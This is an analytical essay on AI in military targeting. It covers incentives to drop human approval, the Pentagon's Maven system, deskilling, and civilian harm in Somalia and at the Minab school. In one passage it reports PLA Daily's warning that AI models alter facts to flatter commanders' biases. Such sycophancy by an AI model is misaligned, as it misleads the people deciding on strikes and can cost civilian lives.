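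People on each side also expect the other to replace soldiers with machines. In *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, the retired US general Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI. His example was a weapon that fires automatically when it detects movement, but he named no such weapon in service. Puranen and Kukkola cite a Chinese observer who expected 60% of US forces to be unmanned by 2030. In the game, such beliefs raise *p* and can lead a state to drop its check even if they are wrong.

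### What armed forces have put into service

This writing is a poor guide to what armies use. CSBA, a Washington think tank, cautions that the Chinese theorists are not authoritative. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders can't accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, and that battlefield command with AI is still distant. Two of the Chinese authors in Puranen and Kukkola's study don't expect drones to operate increasingly outside their commanders' control until around the 2050s.

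Weapons can also arrive sooner than theorists expect. Russian authors wrote in the early 2020s that autonomous combat robots were 10 to 15 years away, but by 2025 Ukrainian intelligence was claiming that Russia's V2U drone could choose its own targets.

The United States has made the largest documented use of AI in targeting. Cameron Stanley stated in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, that US forces used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or about 500 a day. US commanders say people approved the strikes, so this is evidence that competition speeds up the steps before approval, but not that the United States has stopped requiring human approval.

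### Too few soldiers and the wish to spare them

An army that is short of people has a reason to automate regardless of what its rival does. Suppose a unit has 12 drone operators, each flying one drone, and loses eight of the operators. If software lets one operator supervise three drones, the remaining four can still keep 12 drones in the air, but each drone gets at most a third of an operator's attention.

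Staff savings can also remove the incentive to keep the check. When *e* = 5, each state kept its check as long as it trusted the other to do the same. If dropping the check frees staff worth 2 to each state, dropping it against a rival that keeps it gives 4 − 5 + 2 = 1, while keeping it gives 0. Against a rival that drops it, dropping gives −3 and keeping gives −6. Each state now does better without the check whatever the other does, so trust is no longer enough to preserve it.

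Chinese authors add that autonomous weapons are cheap because they need no pressurised cockpit and an army can copy their software instead of training another pilot. Russian authors expect robots to reduce casualties and replace scarce specialists. These are reasons to take soldiers out of danger, which remote control also does. An army has a reason to remove the person's decision as well only if it is short of operators or has a bad radio link.

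Pang Hongliang of China's National Defense University, whom Puranen and Kukkola cite, expects autonomous weapons to make war less expensive and politically easier to wage, so that great powers use force more readily against weaker opponents. Jones and Kinsella also warn that AI could make states more willing to go to war. A counterargument is that robots spare lives, and Pang imagines great powers fighting mainly with machines, at sea or in deserts, far from cities.

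Both could be right, because the argument is about two different numbers. Suppose a government faces four crises and goes to war in one of them, losing 1,000 of its own soldiers and killing 3,000 people on the other side. With robots, it would lose only 200 soldiers per war. If it still fought only one war, robots would save 800 lives. But if the lower losses led it to fight all four, its own losses would fall only to 800, while deaths on the other side would rise to 12,000.

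Nobody has the data to say which view is closer to the truth. The US drone strikes in Yemen, Somalia and Pakistan suggest that governments use force more widely when their own pilots are safe, although the US might have sent crewed aircraft if it had had no drones. Fear of casualties is also a weak restraint on some governments, as Russia's losses in Ukraine show. So far, attack drones have mostly hit occupied vehicles on roads and in towns, which is not the kind of war Pang describes.

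### Reasons to keep the check

Speed wins little in many wars, although the game assumes that it wins something. US forces hit 2,000 targets in Iran in four days and were still striking more than a month later. The war in Ukraine is in its fifth year even though both armies have shortened their targeting chains. Takagi compares enthusiasm for AI with the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet's argument in the 1920s that bombers could win a war by themselves. In the Second World War, no country surrendered because of strategic bombing alone. Speed matters in a duel between two artillery batteries, but a war also depends on ammunition, industry and the will to continue.

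Commanders also want forces that obey them. A government that can't stop its weapons from firing can't credibly offer a ceasefire or limit a war. The Chinese Communist Party has a further reason to want obedient forces, because it insists on controlling the army. Gertz's *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare* describes a PLA report that predicts unmanned warfare will become a primary mode of combat but calls for preserving the Party's control over operations. According to Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc dạy cách đưa AI vào kịch bản tác chiến*, researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology want to teach students that AI only supports decisions and that people keep command. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep this promise.

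A fast weapon that makes mistakes may be worse than a slow one. An artillery battery that fires first, but at a decoy, wastes its shells and reveals its position. Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that PLA Daily has warned of a "severe threat" from AI models that alter facts to suit their users' biases. If a commander hopes that an attack will work, such a model is likely to predict that it will.

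These objections show that *g* and *l* may be small and *e* large, in which case it is rational to keep the check. The objections are weaker where seconds decide the outcome, as in missile defence, and where generals believe that speed wins wars, whether or not it does.

### When both sides automate

If two automated forces face each other, one side's mistake can set off the other side's response. Takagi found PLA Daily articles that warned of unintended first strikes and of military operations moving faster than political leaders can decide.

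Suppose a patrol drone mistakes a fishing boat for an attacker and fires one shot. Ten seconds later the other side's software fires two shots back, and each reply after that comes ten seconds later with twice as many shots. The tenth reply, 100 seconds after the first shot, is 1,024 shots. The incident would become a battle before a president could finish a five-minute briefing. Designers would probably avoid such a crude rule, but neither side knows the other's rules, and nobody can test the two systems together before a crisis.

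Small error rates also add up. If each of two forces has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of firing on a false alarm, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 52%. If human checks catch nine out of ten false alarms, the chance falls to about 7%. The people checking need enough time and evidence to catch false alarms, and they can also escalate a crisis themselves.

States may drop the check despite the danger of accidental escalation. Suppose, in the earlier case where *e* = 2, that accidental escalation lowers each state's payoff by another 5 if both have dropped the check. If its rival has dropped the check, a state now gets −7 by dropping its own and −6 by keeping it, so it does better to keep it. If its rival still has the check, dropping still gives 2. Each state therefore wants to drop its check first and leave the other to be careful.

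No publicly known war has started this way. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that there are still no concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could trigger or escalate a war (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Language models have escalated in simulated crises, but those games did not include automated weapons firing at each other.

### Limits that both sides might accept

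The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

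Bessent's wording is ambiguous. If people take part in every decision, a separate rule about major actions is unnecessary, so that rule may mean that AI can act alone in minor ones. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

An unverified promise can still be useful when each state would keep its check if it trusted the other, because the promise may reduce suspicion enough to persuade them to do so. It does nothing when dropping the check is best whatever the rival does. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that the United States must stay ahead in AI (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The wish to stay ahead would tempt either side to break the agreement.

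Limits are more likely to hold when a rival can observe whether they are kept. Two states could keep armed drones a set distance from a disputed border, announce exercises with autonomous weapons in advance, or agree to call each other before responding to a single shot. Radar can show whether a drone has crossed a line 50 kilometres from the border, but not whether an officer has read a strike request. The line also stops protecting anyone once a war has begun.

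## Why armed forces hand over tasks from the inside

Even without a rival, a headquarters would want to speed up the slowest step in its targeting chain. Each time software takes over that step, another becomes the slowest, and eventually the slowest step is an officer's approval of the strike.

### How the approver becomes the bottleneck

If a targeting chain takes 360 minutes and approval takes 10 of them, approval is about 3% of the total. If software cuts the other 350 minutes to 5, approval becomes 67% of the total and the main cause of delay, even though the approver is no slower than before.

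Rising numbers of targets have the same effect. A hypothetical team finds five possible targets an hour by hand. Its analyst can check 30 an hour, its weaponeer can match 20 to munitions and its approver can decide on six, so nobody falls behind. Detection software then raises the number to 300 an hour, far more than the analyst can check. The command buys software that sorts the detections and passes on the best 50, but the weaponeer can match only 20. It then buys software to do the matching, and all 50 reach the approver, who can still decide on only six. Each purchase solved a real problem but overloaded the next person in the chain, so the command now has a reason to automate approval as well, although nobody had decided that machines should approve strikes.

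GAO's *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 audit of efforts to link US command systems, reports that a targeting team from the 18th Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day during one operation. Officials believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000. If approving each target took 10 minutes, 55 targets would take about nine hours and 5,000 would take 833 hours, the work of 35 officers on duty around the clock. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told GAO that it could already identify and act on ten times as many targets a day as before.

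A command can respond to this bottleneck by appointing more approvers, giving them less to do, or accepting the delay. Approvers are under the most pressure with dynamic targets, when they also have the least time to find a mistake.

### More data than anyone can read

Maxar estimated in 2022 that analysing one day of images would take 85 analyst-years, and CSIS notes that the company has put more satellites into orbit since then. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024. US officials say the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would have to work eight hours a day to read it all.

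No armed force would hire 25,000 people to do this reading, so the software probably took over little that people had been doing. A good argument for using it is that most of the pages would otherwise go unread. But the software also creates work for people. If one page in 10,000 produces an alert, someone has to deal with 600 alerts a day. A command that can process more data also has a reason to collect more.

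Fatigue is another reason to hand over the search. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven began as a way to spare analysts from staring at a screen for 16 hours a day, as reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). He said people get tired and distracted and miss things. This is as true of an approver at the end of a long shift as it is of an analyst searching video, so the same argument could justify automating approval.

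### When success means more targets

Stanley praised Maven's part in striking 13,000 targets in 38 days as "using AI at scale", Harper reports. General Michael Kurilla, who championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged its developers by how efficient targeting became rather than by whether they had finished planned parts of the software, according to Probasco. This was sensible because it let them change course when they found something better. But speed is much easier to measure than accuracy, since a staff knows by evening how many targets it processed that day but may need months to learn which ones were wrong, and sometimes never finds out.

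Suppose one headquarters strikes 100 targets a day, 4 of them wrong, and another strikes 200, 30 of them wrong. The second scores twice as high on targets per day and also hits more correct targets, 170 against 96. But it is worse overall if a wrong strike does more harm than about three correct strikes do good. A daily count of targets leaves out this harm, and it makes an approver who refuses a doubtful target look unproductive.

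Ukraine gives its military units points for hits they confirm with video. Units can spend the points on drones and other equipment in a state-run online market. The BBC reported in 2025 that destroying a tank earned 40 points and damaging one earned 20. The scheme sends scarce drones to units that use them well, and requiring video makes false claims harder.

Rewarding hits with points for new drones may also speed up automation. Suppose two units each launch 100 drones, and every hit earns enough points for two more. A unit that hits 15% of the time gets 30 new drones, while one whose guidance software hits 60% of the time gets 120. The second unit can then launch more drones and earn more points. However, a crew that calls off an attack because it is unsure about a vehicle earns nothing. To find out whether this has made crews less careful, researchers would need records of the attacks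 that crews called off.

### Fewer people to check the work

Software that saves labour gives budget officials a reason to cut posts. Ten analysts who spend 20 minutes on each target nomination can check 200 in a working day of 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the command cuts six posts because the software has made the work easier, the other four analysts have only 8 minutes per nomination to check the same number in a day. If the software then proves worse than promised, the command will need months to recruit and train replacements.

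There is little public evidence that armed forces have cut targeting posts for this reason. The comparison of 20 soldiers with 2,000 staff comes from exercises and does not show that anyone lost a job. In February 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would cut its civilian workforce by 5 to 8%, but it cited efficiency and the president's priorities rather than AI. Such cuts can still encourage automation, because the remaining staff may turn to software to cover the work.

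The Pentagon has also cut staff at an office that looks for faults in its weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic weapons testing, to shrink from 94 people to 46, arguing that some of its work was redundant. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked him to justify the "steep cuts" and his decision to classify the office's weapons reports, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. Press reports in March 2025 said the Pentagon planned to close its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commands prevent civilian deaths.

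Although these decisions do not hand any task to a machine, they leave fewer people looking for problems. An unreliable system is then more likely to enter service, and the officers who use it have less independent evidence of where it fails.

### A permanent budget line

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is a formally approved programme with its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". Rigorous testing may be harder with half as many people in the testing office.

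Funding had been growing for some time. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $480 million with Palantir in May 2024 and raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. For fiscal year 2027, the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management platform, according to CSIS.

Once a trial becomes a program of record, it no longer needs renewing and normally continues unless someone cuts it. Probasco said the armed services had not organised formal training for Maven because it was not yet a program of record, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). Better training should help users spot the software's mistakes, but recruits who train on Maven from the start may never learn to do the work without it. Probasco also worried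 that formal status could stifle the innovation that had made Maven popular.

Maven is replacing older ways of working. On 1 October 2026 the US Marine Corps extended its Maven licence from selected units to the whole service, and Terrill reports that Marines had already replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, Croxton (2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* describes how Maven is also spreading to supply, readiness and budget data. Once a command keeps its data in Maven, adding another function there is usually easier than buying a separate program.

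### Dependence on one supplier

Officials from several organisations told GAO that they feared "vendor lock", in which the Pentagon could not change suppliers without high costs or a lot of rework. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that if Palantir made Maven the military's main command platform, "that would lock them in for a decade."

How hard it would be to leave Palantir depends partly on who owns the platform. Terrill writes that Palantir developed it and the government owns it, while Stanley called it Palantir's "software-as-a-service product". An owner can usually hire another company to maintain its software, but a customer that only rents software may have to rebuild its tools elsewhere. Both descriptions could be partly right if the government owns the data and some parts of the platform.

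The Pentagon has already had trouble replacing Maven's language model. Anthropic's Claude filled that role, but in 2026 the company refused a contract that would have allowed "any lawful use". CSIS reports that Anthropic wanted to keep its existing limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily start using other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work.

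Dependence on a supplier can therefore slow automation as well as encourage it. The Pentagon can't easily get around a sole supplier's limits, at least for a while. But if it can choose among several interchangeable models, it can drop a company that objects to a use. Competition would protect the Pentagon from vendor lock-in, but it would also weaken any limits that individual suppliers set.

### Why the old way is hard to restore

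There is little evidence on how quickly military analysts lose their skills, so the best measurements come from medicine and aviation. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined doctors in Poland who had begun using software that marks possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before it was introduced and in 22% a few months afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. But the doctors' task closely resembles that of an analyst who uses software to help find vehicles in images.

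In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact. They had more trouble tracking their position without the navigation display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If targeting staff are similar, an analyst who has used Maven for years may still recognise a rocket launcher but struggle to work out where to look for one.

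The US Navy has shown that an armed force can bring back an old skill. It stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, when satellite navigation seemed sufficient, and resumed about ten years later, partly because an enemy might disrupt the satellites. Restoring manual targeting would probably be harder. A navigator needs little more than a sextant, a clock and some tables, while a targeting staff needs many people who know one another's jobs and working procedures for passing information between them.

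Regular practice without the software would help. A headquarters that did this one day a month would use about 5% of its working days and would find out which tasks its staff could no longer do. But a command that measures its performance by targets per day will see those days as lost output.

### The case that people become more important

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) that AI will make people more important in war. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to a nearby house. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. Similarly, when AI makes prediction easier, demand for judgement should increase, because each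 prediction is useful only if someone decides what to do about it.

They expect the result to depend on the task:

| | Plenty of good data | Little or poor data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Software has the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky and can cause targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and software work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

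Military history gives some support to the idea that automating some tasks can increase the need for people in others. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) write that machines first took over much of the work of moving and firing, and then much of the work of collecting information. Each change put more strain on the remaining steps and often required more people there. Headquarters, for example, grew as sensors improved. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the same with AI, with junior soldiers having to judge whether a prediction rests on reliable data and whether acting on it would help. They add that good data and clear judgement may be scarce in war, in which case AI would bring more uncertainty and friction within the organisation.

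This can be true even if the people who approve targets are under pressure. Suppose a headquarters considers 50 targets a day and spends 10 minutes judging each, for a total of 500 minutes. With software, it considers 1,000 a day and spends one minute on each. People now spend twice as long judging targets in total, but a tenth as long on each one. Goldfarb and Lindsay could therefore be right that people move to new work even if critics are right that each decision becomes less careful. Armed forces also might not spend more on human judgement even if it becomes more valuable.

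A harder question for their argument is how much judgement people can write down in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that when people can do this, one decision can cover many cases and machines can do the remaining work. For example, a commander might order software to propose every rocket launcher more than 500 metres from a building. The rule will work well in open country, but it would not protect a family camping in the woods near a launcher. A commander under pressure to save time may use such rules even where they fit badly. AI agents that interpret a commander's goals may also take over some of the work that the 2020 essay assigned to people, although they may not do it well.

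### What slows the handover

In 2019 the Pentagon began an effort, now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to let all its forces share data. Six years later, GAO found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending or measure progress. Each service was building its own systems, and several commands could not explain how their projects fitted the overall plan. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely regarded the original slogan of connecting every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic.

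Some of the obstacles are mundane. In operations centres, analysts read data from several screens and retype it into another system, a practice the Pentagon calls "swivel chair" work. Contractors' proprietary connections make it hard to link programs, and officials classify data so restrictively that other units cannot use it. Officials told GAO they knew of nobody working to fix the classification problem. GAO made three recommendations, and its web page still listed all three as open in July 2026.

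Sharing data with allies is difficult too. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found in July that the Air Force's design for connecting US commands with partner networks did not clearly define the standards for full operation. Finished software may wait up to 18 months for permission to run on a military network, though the Pentagon is trying to shorten the wait. Harper reports that the Pentagon also lacks secure computing power, because it cannot train models on classified data in ordinary commercial data centres.

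Retyping data takes little judgement, so these delays are not a form of human control. Removing them could give people more time to judge, if the command lets them use it. The obstacles also make a single platform more attractive, because commands that all use Maven do not have to connect dozens of separate systems. But adopting it everywhere would increase the dependence on Palantir that worried the officials GAO interviewed.

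## What is known about errors and civilian harm

Supporters of targeting software say it spares civilians by making strikes more accurate. Critics say it leads to more mistakes because it leads to more strikes. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* describes the same dispute over Israel's systems in Gaza. Both claims can be true, because total mistakes can rise even as the average strike becomes more accurate, if the number of strikes grows enough.

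### Harm per strike and total harm

Supporters of AI in targeting argue that it could prevent some of the mistakes people make. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) drew on thousands of incidents in Afghanistan, Iraq and other wars to identify what led to civilian deaths. In one, a pilot matched a threat report to the wrong place and attacked civilians and friendly troops there. Software that compares the aim point with the known positions of friendly troops might have warned the pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that others doubt technology can replace professional judgement.

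Total civilian harm is the number of strikes multiplied by the average harm per strike, so it can rise even when each strike does less harm. A force that carries out 100 strikes a month and kills an average of 0.5 civilians per strike kills 50 civilians a month. If software cuts the average to 0.2 but lets the force carry out 400 strikes a month, the force kills 80. The total rises whenever the number of strikes grows by a larger factor (4 in this example) than the harm per strike falls (2.5).

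A defender of the software can argue that the faster campaign may end the war sooner. At the slower pace, 600 civilians die in a year, and the faster campaign kills fewer than that only if the war ends within seven and a half months.

The word "precise" also causes confusion. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett point out that a strike is technically precise if it hits its intended target. By that definition, a missile that hits a school is precise if the staff mistook the school for a barracks and aimed at it. They argue that software also widens the range of people and objects that armed forces treat as targets, so it may increase the number of targets without improving how they are chosen.

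Dorsey and Moffett cite reports of about 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran, and Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes there, according to Foreign Policy in Focus. These figures don't give a reliable rate of deaths per US strike, because Israel was also bombing Iran and its strikes probably caused many of the deaths. They also don't show whether Maven increased or reduced civilian deaths, because nobody knows how many civilians the same campaign would have killed without it.

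### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Katrina Manson's reporting, Maven's computer vision arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at Baledogle, an air base US special forces were using. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) makes a rare comparison of the two years before that date with the two years after. The news site The Intercept published the study jointly with Airwars, which records civilian harm and has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The third row of the table divides the second by the first.

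| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | Over 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Harm per strike therefore rose along with the number of strikes. If it had stayed at the earlier level, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes thus accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the greater harm per strike accounts for the other 19.

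The rise in harm per strike, from one in seven (about 9 of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could be due to chance. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a gap of that size would still appear roughly a quarter of the time.

The rise in the number of strikes in Somalia is too large to be due to chance, but it began before Maven arrived. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities", which removed the rule that commanders must be nearly certain a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who then led US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Amnesty International counted 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. Defense One's *US Airstrikes Soar in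 Somalia* (2017) reported that monitors had tracked nearly 30 strikes by November of that year, so most of the increase in 2017 came before Maven.

The effect of the looser rules on individual strikes is less clear. General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded US forces in Africa, said in April 2017 that he would keep the near-certainty standard anyway (Informed Comment, 2018). But a wider review of 884 air operations between 2007 and 2025, based on Airwars data, linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm commanders may accept (described in Axadle, *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*).

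Shabibi also names the change of rules, approval at lower levels of command and greater use of contractors as possible causes. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If Maven helped with only 30 of the 153, most of the harm was unrelated to it. The looser rules could also have hidden a benefit from Maven, because the toll might have risen further without it. The study supports its conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but it does not show that Maven increased harm, although the headline could be read that way.

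It also tested an early version of Maven. Manson writes that the first Maven models detected less than 30% of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. Palantir joined the project later, so the results are weak evidence about today's Maven Smart System.

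A fairer comparison would be between April to November 2017, when the new rules applied but Maven had not arrived, and the period after it arrived. But the first period includes only a few dozen strikes. Yemen could serve as a second comparison if Maven was not in use there, since Trump loosened the rules there too.

The death counts are uncertain in both periods. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's tally for 2018, reproduced on Airwars' *Somalia* page, lists 45 air strikes and between 2 and 11 civilian deaths. One Airwars (2018) entry, for a strike that reportedly injured three to five people, has a single source, and Airwars grades it "contested". Minimum counts leave out many doubtful deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* timeline for 2017 gives a range of 0 to 5 civilian deaths for a strike on 6 December, so that strike adds nothing to a minimum count. US Africa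 Command (Africom) denied carrying out any strike in the area that day.

Official counts of civilian deaths are much lower than outside estimates. Al Jazeera, citing the Guardian, says Africom confirms only six civilian deaths in all its years operating in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170. The Intercept (2019) reported that Africom first said an April 2018 strike near El Buur had killed no civilians, then admitted a year later that it had killed a woman and a child.

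### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version of the Somalia study on Airwars' website, reports that helicopters also attacked a vehicle about 300 metres from the compound, in which a farm labourer called Barakat and two friends were going home from an olive press. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected the vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

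On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat, which is part of the step that doctrine calls "fix". Still, nobody would have attacked the vehicle if nobody had noticed it. An accuracy test would count this detection as a success, so better scores on such tests do not guarantee fewer civilian deaths. A single case can't show how often this happens, or how often the same software warned troops of a real attacker.

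### How errors add up along the chain

Most strikes depend on several steps, and each can go wrong. The AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual project made with Airwars, follows AI through all of them. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, explains in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that armed forces feed the output of one algorithm into the next, and that each algorithm has its own flaws.

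If four steps are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). About 19 of every 100 targets would then have at least one error. The harm depends on the error, since using too large a bomb does not do the same harm as hitting the wrong building.

Khlaaf puts the baseline accuracy of such systems at 30 to 60% and compares this to indiscriminate targeting. Four steps that were each right 60% of the time would all be right only 13% of the time. But the published figures in that range, such as Maven's 60% for tanks in 2024, seem to measure the share of targets the software finds, which doesn't show how often shells are sent to the wrong place.

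Steps that share data tend to fail together. If all four rely on one record that is wrong 5% of the time, the chain is right 95% of the time, compared with 81% if the steps were independent. However, the remaining errors are much harder to notice. For example, suppose four analysts each have a 5% chance of mistaking a certain school for a barracks. All four will make the mistake about six times in a million if they use separate evidence, but one time in 20 if they read the same file. Their agreement will then look like confirmation, even though it comes from a single source.

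Human review restores much of the lost protection if the reviewer gathers new evidence. If a reviewer orders fresh satellite images and catches 80% of the 19 wrong targets, about 4 remain, and the share of correct targets rises from 81% to 96%. Khlaaf gives an example from Gaza in which a language model mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught the error, but a reviewer can only do so by checking the original words instead of the translation.

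### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab while children were in class. UN and Iranian officials gave an early toll of at least 168 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). In April the prosecutor in Minab put the final toll at 156, which *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) itemises as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

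The US government first denied striking the area. NPR later confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not released its full investigation, so most public information about it comes from officials who told Bloomberg anonymously that investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI.

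The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as theirs. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites Bloomberg's finding that satellite images showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. US analysts noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. The published accounts are not fully consistent, because an image of that age would date from about 2019, after the walls and the pitch appeared.

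Maven's part was less direct. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the software helped staff do much of the work on target lists in minutes rather than hours, and that no one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some staff at US Central Command (Centcom) expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. But Palantir, which supplies Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data "nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

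Palantir has since added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a source told Bloomberg that the tools had already found anomalies. Some of this checking needs no AI. For example, a simple rule could hold back every target whose latest image is more than a year old until someone has looked at a newer image.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not show that an AI system decided to attack the school. The public does not know whether Maven suggested the site or only passed on an entry from an older list, whether a language model was involved, or whether anyone looked at a recent image before approving the strike.

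The record was wrong long before the war, and staff working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. US strikes had also gone badly wrong without Maven. In 2015, two years before the project began, US forces bombed a hospital in Afghanistan and killed 42 people (Hathaway and Khan, 2024, *“Mistakes” in War*). Lawfare concludes that the fault at Minab lay in the Pentagon's process for choosing targets, not in the use of AI. But Maven had become part of that process, and by saving hours of work it may also have removed the time in which someone would have noticed a football pitch.

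The Minab strike also shows why averages can mislead. Its 156 deaths are about 9% of the 1,700 civilian deaths reported in Iran. A force can carry out thousands of strikes with a low average death toll until one strike based on a bad record raises it.

### The critics in Congress and the military's reply

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington that targeting may move faster than people can verify the information, and that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Khlaaf considers the line between decision support and autonomous weapons superficial when people under time pressure simply accept the AI's recommendation. The Brennan Center, a law and policy think tank, has warned that untested military AI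 could cause "excessive civilian harm", as Wilkins reports in *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*.

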